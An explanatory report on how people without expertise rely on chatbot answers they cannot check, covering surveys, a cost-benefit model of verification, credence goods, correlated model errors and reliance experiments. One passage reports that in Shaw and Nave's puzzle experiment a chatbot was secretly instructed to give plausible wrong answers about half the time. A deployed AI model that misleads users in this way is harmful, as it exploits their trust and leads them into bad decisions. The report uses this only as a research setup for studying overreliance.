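# Overreliance on AI by People Who Cannot Check Its Answers

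## Using AI for decisions one cannot check

Overreliance on AI means acting on an AI answer that is wrong. The risk is greatest for people who cannot easily tell a wrong answer from a right one. Chatbots have put many people in that position, because anyone can now ask one whether a rash needs a doctor or whether a landlord may keep a deposit.

Suppose a shop owner wants help on Saturdays but would rather not run a payroll. The owner asks a chatbot whether the new worker can be an independent contractor, who sends invoices and handles their own tax, instead of an employee. Within seconds, the chatbot gives a clear, well-organized answer that this is allowed if the two sign a contract describing the worker as a contractor. They sign one, and the worker starts that weekend. But the answer is wrong, because under the law where the shop operates, a worker's status depends on who controls the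 work. Since the owner sets the hours, the worker has been an employee from the first day, and the owner owes tax on the wages without knowing it.

The case is invented, but questions like it are common. *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026), an analysis by ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, reports that legal and compliance questions make up 10% of active business owners' use of the chatbot.

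A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a kind of AI that produces text from patterns learned in training. The same process produces true and false answers, and a false one can read just as well. Researchers call the output a hallucination when it is plausible but false, or has no support in any source. The owner's bad answer may have been a hallucination, or it may have been a reasonable reply to a question that didn't mention that the owner set the hours. Either way, it doesn't match the ground truth, which is the correct answer or real outcome that someone could check it against.

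Reliance is letting an AI answer affect a decision. The owner relied on the answer by signing the contract, and because the answer was wrong, this was overreliance. If the answer had been right and the owner had rejected it, that would have been underreliance, which has its own costs, such as a payroll the shop did not need. Appropriate reliance is following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. None of these terms implies carelessness. Someone with good reasons to believe an answer still overrelies if the answer is false.

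Surveys mostly measure trust, which is an attitude, rather than reliance, which is a behavior. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) asked 2,002 adults in December 2025 how much they trusted the accuracy of information from LLMs. Between 63% and 70% trusted it at least somewhat on each of five subjects, including health and legal matters, though on most topics people trusted experts more. The survey figures don't show how many respondents had ever acted on a chatbot's answer.

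### Doubting, checking and acting

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people handle wrong AI answers and separates three things that studies tend to conflate. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong and may need checking. Verification is checking it against something else. Reliance is whether the answer affects the decision. People can doubt an answer without checking it, and they can check it without the result deciding whether they rely on it.

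The shop owner might well have doubts but sign anyway, because it is Thursday night, the worker starts on Saturday, and a lawyer would cost more than the first month's wages. Such skepticism without verification seems to be common. Verian's *Despite widespread concerns, nearly seven in ten Britons use AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,427 adults in Great Britain in which 60% of those who turn to AI for legal, financial or personal advice said they were concerned about the accuracy of its results.

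The owner might instead check the answer on a government page about employment status, find a line saying that contractors usually send invoices, and take this as confirmation. Because a person can look something up and still miss the error, Blanchard and colleagues divide verification into two layers, the attempt and the success. Even a successful check may change nothing. The owner might read the page properly, see that the arrangement is doubtful, and keep it because the worker has already started.

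Reliance needs neither of the other two, since the owner may just read the answer and act on it. A person can also refuse an answer without having found anything wrong with it. Someone who distrusts chatbots on principle does this, and misses the good answers along with the bad.

Blanchard and colleagues describe two ways users come to doubt an LLM's answer. The answer may look implausible or conflict with what the user already knows, or the user may know that LLMs tend to get certain kinds of content wrong, such as citations or policy clauses. Both are difficult for non-experts. Someone who has never read employment law knows little that could contradict the answer, and learning which subjects are risky requires experience with errors that somebody has caught.

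The distinction matters for reading the research. Of the eighteen studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, all deal with reliance, six with verification and two with skepticism. Suppose an experiment adds some feature to a chatbot and people then follow fewer wrong answers. They may have caught the errors, or they may have grown warier of everything, correct answers included. A measure of reliance on wrong answers alone cannot separate the two. (General warnings, the cheapest such feature, had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review.)

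### Three ways to lack the right answer

People who cannot check an answer are not all in the same difficulty.

Sometimes a correct answer exists, but the user cannot find or understand it. For example, the legal rule on contractors is public, and an employment lawyer could probably settle a plain case in a few minutes. A business owner may not know which statute applies, or may find it and misjudge what a term like "control" covers. The owner lacks training that other people have, so in principle the owner could solve the problem by paying one of them or asking a friend who can help.

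Sometimes the correct answer isn't known until after the decision has to be made. If the worker's situation is borderline, no text settles it in advance. A court or tax authority will settle it later, perhaps after two years, once the worker has complained or an inspector has visited. Until then, a lawyer can give a useful estimate of the ruling but can't be certain of it.

Sometimes people never find out whether the advice they followed was good. Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot whether to raise prices by 10%, raises them on its advice, and sees sales dip slightly over the next quarter. The owner can't know what sales would have been at the old prices, because the season, the weather and a competitor's sale also affected the result. An experienced retailer could make a better guess but couldn't be sure either.

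The three cases call for different help. A link to the statute may help someone who could not find it, but there is nothing to link to for the pricing decision. People also learn different things from them. A person who learns that an answer was wrong can trust the next one less. The owner who raised prices doesn't learn whether the chatbot's advice was good, and may take a tolerable quarter as evidence that it was. Similarly, if the Saturday worker never complains and no inspector ever calls, the owner will remember the contractor advice as correct.

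### Who asks, and how many

A non-expert user is someone making a decision in a field where they lack the training to judge an answer. Laypeople asking about their health, money or legal rights are the largest group. Professionals are also non-experts outside their own field, such as a dentist with a question about a commercial lease. A professional who works alone has a related problem even within their field, because no colleague reads the work before it goes out. Small firms usually have no specialist to ask. OpenAI describes founders who do the marketing, finance and legal work themselves, and the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales, notes that small businesses rarely have in-house legal capacity.

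About half of American adults now use chatbots and roughly a quarter do so daily, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people. Most of that use does not involve advice. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a June Pew survey of 3,488 adults, in which 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor, the reason closest to a decision.

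The UK government's science and technology department, DSIT (2026), surveyed 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026. In the three months before they answered, 59% had used generative AI, and 16% of the users who answered online had used it for support with legal or financial issues. That works out at around 9% of all adults. Verian's figure was 21%, but its question also covered personal advice, which probably explains much of the gap.

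Estimates of the share of small firms using AI range from under a fifth to more than half. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives the lowest estimate. Etheridge and Morais's *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, which uses a British Chambers of Commerce survey, gives the highest. Estimates from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) and from a survey by the twelve US Federal Reserve Banks, reported in Fed Small Business' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026), fall in between.

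| Source | Firms | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau, December 2025 to May 2026 | US, four or fewer employees | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | under 20% |
| ONS, June 2026 | UK, 0 to 9 employees | at least one AI technology | 28% |
| Fed Small Business, autumn 2025 | US, 1 to 499 employees | the business or its employees currently use AI | 46% |
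| Etheridge and Morais, early 2026 | UK, nearly 700 small and medium firms | AI in some form | over half |

The official figures deserve more weight because the Federal Reserve Banks' survey is a convenience sample of firms that chose to answer. But the official figures may miss people who use AI informally for decisions they cannot check. ONS found that 55% of working people use AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses with ten or more employees use it, and suggests that individuals may be using the tools informally on their own. An owner who types a tax question into a phone after closing time may not think of it as the business using AI.

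These surveys also don't measure how often firms take advice from AI, as opposed to having it write an advertisement. The closest estimates all come from companies with something to sell. OpenAI estimates that at least four million people in the United States used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan, start, run or grow a business. LegalZoom, which sells legal services to business owners, surveyed 1,000 current and aspiring owners for *AI and Entrepreneurship in 2026* (2026) and found that 33% had used AI in place of business planning or consulting services and 30% in place of accounting or bookkeeping. In a survey of 500 small and medium UK firms, commissioned by the vendor Ravical and reported by TechRadar, 70% said they often or always act on AI advice about finance, tax or business before they consult their accountant. I would not rely on the exact percentages, but sources with less of a stake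 also show that owners ask AI such questions. For *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses*, Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms (2026) read more than 8,500 written answers that owners gave the Federal Reserve Banks in 2024, and found that some used AI instead of a search engine for matters such as legal or tax policy. One respondent added that the output "must always be confirmed, as the information is frequently incorrect."

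### When the alternative is no advice

Telling people not to ask chatbots questions whose answers they cannot judge would leave many of them with no realistic source of advice. About 32% of adults in England and Wales who have a legal problem get no professional support, often because of cost or because they do not know where to turn, according to the Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*. Small firms do no better. In the Board's 2021 survey of more than 10,000 of them, conducted before ChatGPT existed, only a quarter of those with a legal issue used professional help, while around half dealt with it entirely alone or did nothing.

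Cost is also a reason people use AI for health information. In a West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults (HealthDay, 2026), 27% of recent users of AI for health information said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% said they could not. Cost explains only part of this use. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults, so the heaviest users are not, on the whole, the people with the least access to a doctor.

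A small-business column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reads, "AI cannot be relied upon 100%. But what adviser can?" This is a fair point. As a made-up example, suppose a chatbot correctly answers 85 of 100 yes-or-no questions about employment law, and a business owner guessing alone gets 60 right. An owner who cannot tell the good answers from the bad can follow all of them or ignore all of them. Following them all leads to 15 mistakes, all from overreliance, while ignoring them all leads to 40, including at least 25 where the chatbot was right. If all mistakes are equally serious, the owner should follow the chatbot despite the overreliance. To make fewer than 15 mistakes, the owner needs a way to identify the bad answers.

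This arithmetic can be misleading because mistakes rarely do equal harm. Wrongly treating an employee as a contractor may lead to back taxes and penalties, while the opposite error means some extra paperwork and payroll tax, so 15 expensive mistakes could be worse than 40 cheap ones. It can also be misleading because people without advice do not always guess. They often do nothing or take the cautious course, and a confident wrong answer can lead them to do something they would otherwise have avoided. Without a chatbot, the shop owner might have put the worker on the payroll to be safe, or not hired anyone.

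Human advisers give correct answers more often, and their clients can also have some protection when the advice is wrong. The Legal Services Board warns that people who use an AI legal tool directly may have neither the professional oversight nor the established complaints process that a regulated solicitor's clients have. If a solicitor had given the shop owner the same bad advice, the owner could have made a complaint.

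## What a check costs a non-expert and what it can catch

To do better than following every chatbot answer, a person has to check some of them. But a check takes time or money, and it can miss an error or lead the person to reject a correct answer. Non-experts tend to spend more time or money on a check than experts do, miss more errors, and reject more correct answers. Sometimes the gap is so large that they are better off not checking.

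A simple formula shows how these things combine. It is an illustration, not a description of how anyone decides. Checking pays when

p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·G > c

The first part is the average loss that checking avoids, where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the error, and L is the loss avoided when it does. The second part is the average value lost by rejecting good advice, where f is the chance that the checker wrongly rejects a right answer and G is the value then lost. The check is worthwhile only if the first part minus the second exceeds c, the cost of the check.

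Suppose a wrong answer about the Saturday worker costs the shop owner $2,000, and rejecting a right one costs $500 in needless payroll work. Suppose too that the chatbot is wrong one time in ten. These figures are invented, but the error rate is plausible. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested models on legal questions, and the best model got 9.5% wrong.

| Who checks | d | f | Errors caught, on average | Right answers lost, on average | Gain before the cost | Cost (c) |
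|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert | 0.9 | 0.02 | $180 | $9 | $171 | $10 |
| The shop owner | 0.2 | 0.1 | $40 | $45 | −$5 | $60 |
| A professional the owner hires | 0.9 | 0.02 | $180 | $9 | $171 | $300 |

An expert who glances at the answer gains $171 for $10 of time, so the expert should check. The owner would lose $5 by checking, even if the hour or two it takes cost nothing. A hired professional is as accurate as the expert but charges $300, so hiring one is worthwhile only when the loss at stake exceeds about $3,430.

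The owner's check falls short mainly on accuracy. At these stakes, even a free check is worth doing only if it is at least 2.25 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. That ratio is 45 for the expert's check and only 2 for the owner's. A link to a source may make the check cheaper, but that helps this owner only if it also makes the error easier to see. At higher stakes, the owner's check becomes worthwhile once the loss passes $5,250, but by then hiring the professional is about $160 better.

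Checking also takes more time and money in places with poor infrastructure. *Alignment Debt* (2025) attributes this to unreliable connections, the price of mobile data, paywalls and a shortage of local reference sources. Gaps in training data can also make a chatbot's answers less dependable in some of these places, so the people who have the most errors to catch may also need the most time and money to look for them.

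The owner also does not know p or d, a difficulty the formula leaves out. Someone who catches one error in five has no way of noticing the other four, and may believe that the checks work well. Training cannot always raise d either, because in a borderline case even a good lawyer can catch only the errors that are recognizable before the ruling.

### When the chatbot gets better

If the chatbot is wrong only one time in a hundred, the expert's gain from checking falls from $171 to about $8. That is less than the $10 a check costs, so checking isn't worthwhile even for the expert.

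*When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay credited to Adam Stein and three AI tools, argues that the main danger of a reliable system is that people who work with it gradually stop checking it and then miss the errors that remain. The essay describes non-experts as the most exposed, because experts at least keep the skills to recognize a bad answer.

The invented numbers support only part of this. Out of 1,000 answers, the worse chatbot gives 100 wrong ones, and an expert who checks them all catches 90 and acts on 10. The better chatbot gives 10 wrong ones, and the expert, who no longer checks, acts on all 10. The expert makes as many bad decisions as before, but saves $10,000 in checking and no longer rejects 18 right answers. The shop owner, who never checked, goes from 100 bad decisions to 10. On these figures, non-experts gain the most from a better chatbot.

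That holds only while the amount at stake in each decision stays the same. Stein also argues that AI leads people to attempt complex tasks they otherwise wouldn't have. If a more reliable chatbot leads the owner to take on decisions with $20,000 at stake instead of $2,000, the 10 remaining errors cost as much as the earlier 100.

### Whether people check when it pays

Before 2022, most experiments had found that showing people an AI's explanation did not stop them from accepting its wrong answers, and some researchers attributed this to cognitive bias. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed instead that people decide whether to check by weighing the effort against the benefit. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants recruited online.

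Each participant had to pick which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, not a language model, suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. In some conditions, it also showed the path it had supposedly taken. When the suggestion was wrong, that path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

People accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones, which they could solve themselves with little effort. Highlighting the path made no clear difference in easy and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the hardest, where it saved the most work. Overreliance was higher with a written list of steps ("left, up, right") than with a highlighted path, and the list seemed no better than no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall,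 and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, participants could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up more for an explanation that highlighted the path than for a written one, and more in a medium-difficulty maze than in an easy one.

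These results are good evidence that effort and reward can affect overreliance. They are weaker evidence about the shop owner, because checking a maze takes no expertise. Everyone knows that a path may not cross a wall, so anyone who looks closely enough will recognize the error. The experiments varied how much work the check took and how much it was rewarded, but barely tested whether people could recognize an error when they saw one. The stakes were also low and the explanations were perfect, as Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge.

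The paper's appendix reports a less encouraging result. The team had earlier begun two studies with questions about Wikipedia passages, a task closer to checking a chatbot's answer. The effects did not appear large, and the team stopped both studies well short of the planned number of participants. Their explanation is that even the harder version was easy, because people could skim five paragraphs for the key words. This is plausible, but it means the evidence for the theory still comes mostly from maze tasks.

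A later experiment with a real chatbot fits the theory less well. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Three answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could search the web freely, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Whether an answer was wrong had no detectable effect on whether they looked elsewhere. Checking seemed to be a habit, since 82 people opened ordinary websites for every question and 63 opened them for none.

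The participants did respond to their own estimate of p, and were more likely to open a website when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. But the estimate was poor. It led them to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were slightly less accurate overall. Those who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer about it.

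The number of ordinary websites people visited did not predict their accuracy either, which suggests a low d. This is partly because the team chose questions on which search results mislead. One question was which non-primate animal was first shown to recognize itself in a mirror. The answer is the bottlenose dolphin, in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of elephants became more famous, and many pages wrongly say elephants were first. Someone who checked the chatbot's wrong answer, elephants, could easily find a page that confirmed it.

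Yazan and colleagues did not vary how much effort checking took or the reward, which was only ten pence a question, so their results do not refute the maze studies. People may well check more when more is at stake, as interviewees and survey respondents say they do. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reported being more likely to verify an answer when an error would matter more, and also when their own knowledge was less useful for judging it. The formula supports the first reason for checking, but the second is riskier to rely on because the person who knows least about a subject also tends to be the worst at checking it.

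### Advice as a credence good

Economists have studied a similar problem with human experts for half a century. A driver whose mechanic replaces a part gets a working car back, but often cannot tell whether the old part needed replacing. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) calls services like this credence goods, meaning that buyers cannot judge their quality even after using them.

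The term "credence good" adds a third category to an older classification of goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) illustrates the first two with everyday purchases. People can judge clothes by inspecting them before they buy, and wine by drinking it afterwards. Neither inspecting nor using a credence good is enough to judge it. According to *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), the customer still worries after the repair is done and the bill is paid.

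A chatbot's answer can belong to any of these groups, depending on who asks and what they ask about. An employment lawyer can judge the contractor advice by reading it, as a shopper can judge a coat by inspecting it. Anyone can judge a recipe by cooking it. For the shop owner, the contractor advice is a credence good unless an inspector visits, and the advice to raise prices may always be one.

The economic literature is mostly about fraud. A mechanic who both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair can profit from recommending unnecessary repairs. A general-purpose chatbot does not usually sell the repair, so that incentive is weaker, but the customer knows just as little. That ignorance also weakens two of the usual protections, reputation and competition, because both depend on customers noticing bad service and going elsewhere. A user who never discovers that the advice was bad will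 return to the same chatbot and recommend it to friends.

### Judging the source instead of the answer

People who cannot judge an answer may still be able to judge its source. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice, while remaining a novice, could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as credentials, the experts' interests, and their track records. His conclusion about human experts was mixed. Most of this evidence is weaker for chatbots.

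A novice will find it hard to judge experts' arguments because many of the steps are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only someone in the field can tell whether they are true. A novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman considers quick, smooth replies a much weaker sign of mastery, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more. Smoothness is close to worthless as a sign with a chatbot, since its false answers can read as well as its true ones. Blanchard and colleagues point out that asking for an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

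But a non-expert can check some steps in an argument. The shop owner does not know what the law means by control, but does know who sets the worker's hours. If the owner asks which facts the contractor advice depends on, and the chatbot lists "the worker chooses when to work", an owner who sets the hours can see at once that the advice does not fit. The list might omit the fact that matters, so the advice could pass this check and still be wrong. Still, the check takes almost no effort and uses knowledge the chatbot lacks.

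#### A second opinion from another chatbot

Agreement seems the easiest evidence to collect, since the owner can ask three chatbots the same question in a few minutes. Goldman warns that when a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers, however many there are. A second opinion supports the first only if the second source is more likely to agree when the first is right than when it is wrong. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's general principle about non-independent opinions is sometimes false.

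Researchers have measured how much chatbots' errors overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly. The figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law*, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

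Different models may continue to share errors even as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. Using products from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

A second chatbot can still be useful even if it shares some of the first one's errors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it agrees with 95% of the first one's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If the first is wrong one time in ten, agreement lowers the chance of error only from 10% to about 7%, but disagreement raises it to 47%. After a disagreement, the owner would do better to drop the answer or pay the professional than to follow it. In the formula, this second chatbot has a d of 0.4 and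 an f of 0.05, so rejecting every answer the two disagree on gains about $57 before the small cost of asking, whereas the owner's own check lost $5.

The experiment by Yazan and colleagues gives some support for this. People who tended to consult other AI sources were more accurate overall, though this is a correlation and those people may have differed in other ways. They were no more accurate on the questions where they opened more AI sources than they usually did. The sensible way to use a second chatbot is to treat disagreement with the first as a warning. Agreement between the two should reassure the owner very little, but many people rely on it. Participants in the same experiment most often named agreement between sources as their reason for choosing an answer.

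Goldman's account also suggests that a better second source would either reach its view independently, as a second eyewitness does, or examine the first source's reasons closely enough to reject them if they are bad. An accountant who reads the chatbot's answer critically meets this standard, unlike a website that repeats the same popular mistake.

#### Credentials, interests and track records

A license or degree shows a novice that people in the field have examined someone and found them competent. A chatbot's closest equivalent is a benchmark score, which is a weaker credential. Benchmark questions usually include the relevant facts, whereas the shop owner left out who set the hours. A score also measures performance across a whole set of questions. It can help the owner estimate p if the test covered the right field and country, but it cannot show whether this answer is wrong.

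Conflicts of interest are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of cancer-drug research, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice has similar reason for caution when a chatbot on a payroll company's website recommends buying payroll software. Checking for such conflicts helps much less with an ordinary hallucination. A general-purpose chatbot has no stake in the contractor advice but can still get it wrong, so finding no conflict of interest should not reassure the owner much.

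Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence a novice can use. A novice cannot confirm beforehand that an eclipse will occur on a certain day in 2130, but anyone in the right place on that day can see whether it does. Someone whose predictions keep coming true evidently knows something, and a novice can tell this without learning astronomy. Similarly, a customer can see whether a repaired air conditioner runs.

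Chatbots can earn this kind of record on tasks with visible results, such as fixing a spreadsheet or a dishwasher. But fifty working spreadsheet formulas are weak evidence of how well a chatbot handles credence goods such as advice on employment law, where the owner seldom learns of the errors. An owner could build a more relevant record by asking questions that an accountant or lawyer has already settled for the business. Even so, a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten has a 12% chance of getting 20 such questions right in a row, if its errors are independent. One shop is unlikely to have enough settled questions to tell a fairly good chatbot from a very good one, and the developer may replace the model before the owner has finished testing it.

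Organizations that test chatbots on hundreds of questions with known answers can do this much better, if they publish results by field and keep them up to date. For a particular decision, the owner can still look for two signs of trouble that take little effort to find: a fact about the shop that does not fit the answer, and a second source that disagrees. Either is a reason to stop or to pay for advice. The answer may still be wrong if neither appears, so a professional is worth the fee when enough money is at stake.

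## How overreliance is measured, and why wrong answers are accepted

Someone who acts on a chatbot's wrong answer may have believed the same thing before asking. If the shop owner had always assumed that a signed contract settles a worker's status, the chatbot's advice changed nothing. Researchers studying overreliance therefore need to find out what people would have decided alone. Some ask each person twice, before and after the advice, while others compare people who have a chatbot with people who don't.

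### Answering before and after the advice

In a two-stage experiment, participants answer a question alone, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. The researchers know the right answer and control whether the advice matches it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) ran such an experiment with 400 people recruited online, mainly to test three ways of changing how the advice looked. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and estimated the number of beans in two jars. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the advice beforehand, and participants saw a good or a bad version at random.

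The analysis leaves out cases where a person's first answer already agrees with the advice, because there is nothing to decide. In the remaining cases, the person can switch to the advised answer or keep their own.

| | Switches to the advice | Keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is better than the first answer | Positive LLM reliance (PL) | Negative self-reliance (NS), or underreliance |
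| The advice is no better | Negative LLM reliance (NL), or overreliance | Positive self-reliance (PS) |

Two rates follow from these counts:

Relative LLM reliance (RLR) = PL / (PL + NS)

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = PS / (PS + NL)

On a multiple-choice question, RLR is the share of people with a wrong first answer who adopt correct advice. In the simplest case, RSR is the share of people with a correct first answer who reject wrong advice. Bo and colleagues also include in RSR people who start with one wrong answer and see a different wrong one. Switching to the other wrong answer doesn't help them, so it counts as overreliance. The overreliance rate is 1 − RSR. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used ChatGPT-5, reports two similar measures, called agreement with correct predictions and recovery from incorrect ones.

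A hypothetical example shows why both rates are needed. Of 100 people, 50 start with a wrong answer and see correct advice, and the other 50 start with a correct answer and see wrong advice. A similar group of 100 people then goes through the same experiment with a warning added to the advice.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Start wrong and switch to right advice | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
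| Start right and resist wrong advice | 15 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| RLR | 80% | 60% |
| RSR | 30% | 50% |
| Overreliance (1 − RSR) | 70% | 50% |
| People with the right answer at the end | 55 | 55 |

The warning lowered the overreliance rate from 70% to 50%, but it made people follow all advice less, and they lost as many right answers as they gained. A study that reported only overreliance would make the warning look like a success.

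The researchers chose to split the advice evenly between right and wrong, which makes the warning look more useful than it would be with a more accurate chatbot. Suppose 90 people start wrong and see right advice, while only 10 start right and see wrong advice. With the same rates, 75 people end up right without the warning and 59 with it. The warning would then be worth having only if following wrong advice did much more harm than ignoring right advice.

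Bo and colleagues combine the two rates into an appropriate reliance ratio, RLR / (1 − RSR). It compares how often people follow right advice with how often they follow wrong advice, and a value of 1 means that they follow both equally often. The ratio can rise without anyone being better off, as it does in the example, from 1.14 to 1.20. In the real experiment, people who saw unmodified LSAT advice had an RLR of 66% and an RSR of 44%. Their ratio was 1.17, so they followed right advice only slightly more often than wrong advice.

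Across all versions of the advice, participants got 36% of the LSAT questions right on their own and 46% after seeing the advice. They would have got 62% right if everyone had switched answers exactly when switching helped.

#### Advice about numbers

Someone who estimates a number can move part of the way toward the advice. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

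A weight of advice of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. For example, one jar held 403 chickpeas. Someone who guesses 200, sees advice of 300 and settles on 250 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The advice is wrong, but moving toward it improves the estimate, so this is not overreliance.

How much people seem to rely on advice depends on how far their guesses must move toward it to count as reliance. In the bean task, 80% of responses counted if any real movement was enough, 61% if people had to move more than halfway, and 33% if they had to move nearly all the way. The weight given to advice is the change in a person's guess divided by the gap between the advice and their first guess, so it can become extreme when that gap is small. One response went from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, a weight of −69.3. Bo and colleagues left such extreme values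 out of that part of the analysis.

### People who have no first answer

In a two-stage experiment, participants give their own answer before seeing the advice, but a non-expert may not have a considered view to give. A shop owner who has never thought about employment status could only guess, and giving up a guess is different from giving up a considered view. Bo and colleagues deliberately chose questions that anyone could reason about, rather than ones whose answers people either know or don't know. That makes the results easier to interpret, but it excludes most of what non-experts ask chatbots about law, tax or medicine.

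Bo and colleagues acknowledge that asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice makes them think, which can reduce overreliance. They also acknowledge that many users will go straight to the chatbot, so their figures could underestimate overreliance in ordinary use. However, they argue that showing the advice immediately can inflate overreliance in an experiment, because people recruited online have little reason to care about the task.

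Comparing separate groups does not require participants to give a first answer. One group works alone, another has a chatbot, and the difference in their results shows the chatbot's overall effect. However, researchers cannot tell which individuals changed their minds, so they cannot calculate RLR and RSR. The two largest sets of experiments described below both compare groups.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

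In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven short puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first of three experiments, 121 people solved puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer about half the time and a tempting wrong answer otherwise, always with a short explanation. People who had the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

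The table shows the share of puzzles people solved, including those on which they had a chatbot but didn't open it. The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether payment and feedback would help. Its figures for working alone come from the one puzzle each person attempted without access to a chatbot.

| | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
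| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and those who worked alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, wrong advice replaced a right answer with a wrong one in about 27 of every 100 consultations.

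Right advice improved people's results more than wrong advice harmed them. If the chatbot were right half the time, people with it would solve about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than people without it. If their behavior stayed the same, they would do better with the chatbot as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

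Shaw and Nave call the pattern cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They see it as evidence for a third system of thinking that operates outside the brain, in addition to fast intuition and slow deliberation. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both researchers work, has presented the theory to managers. The experiments support the theory only indirectly, because Shaw and Nave classed every consultation in which someone followed a wrong answer as surrender, without observing how hard the person had thought. Someone who worked through the explanation and found it convincing would count the same as someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation.

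Across all the experiments, people who received a wrong answer followed it 73% of the time. In 20% of cases they rejected it and solved the puzzle, and in 7% they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. With a 30-second limit, only 6% rejected the advice and solved the puzzle, while 14% rejected it and failed. Doubting a wrong answer helps only if the person can find a better one, which takes time even for a puzzle and may be impossible for a non-expert with a legal question.

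#### What payment and feedback changed

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer. They also learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among people who had neither payment nor feedback. They also followed right answers slightly more often (92% versus 88%). Unlike the warning in the invented example, payment and feedback together made people better at telling right advice from wrong.

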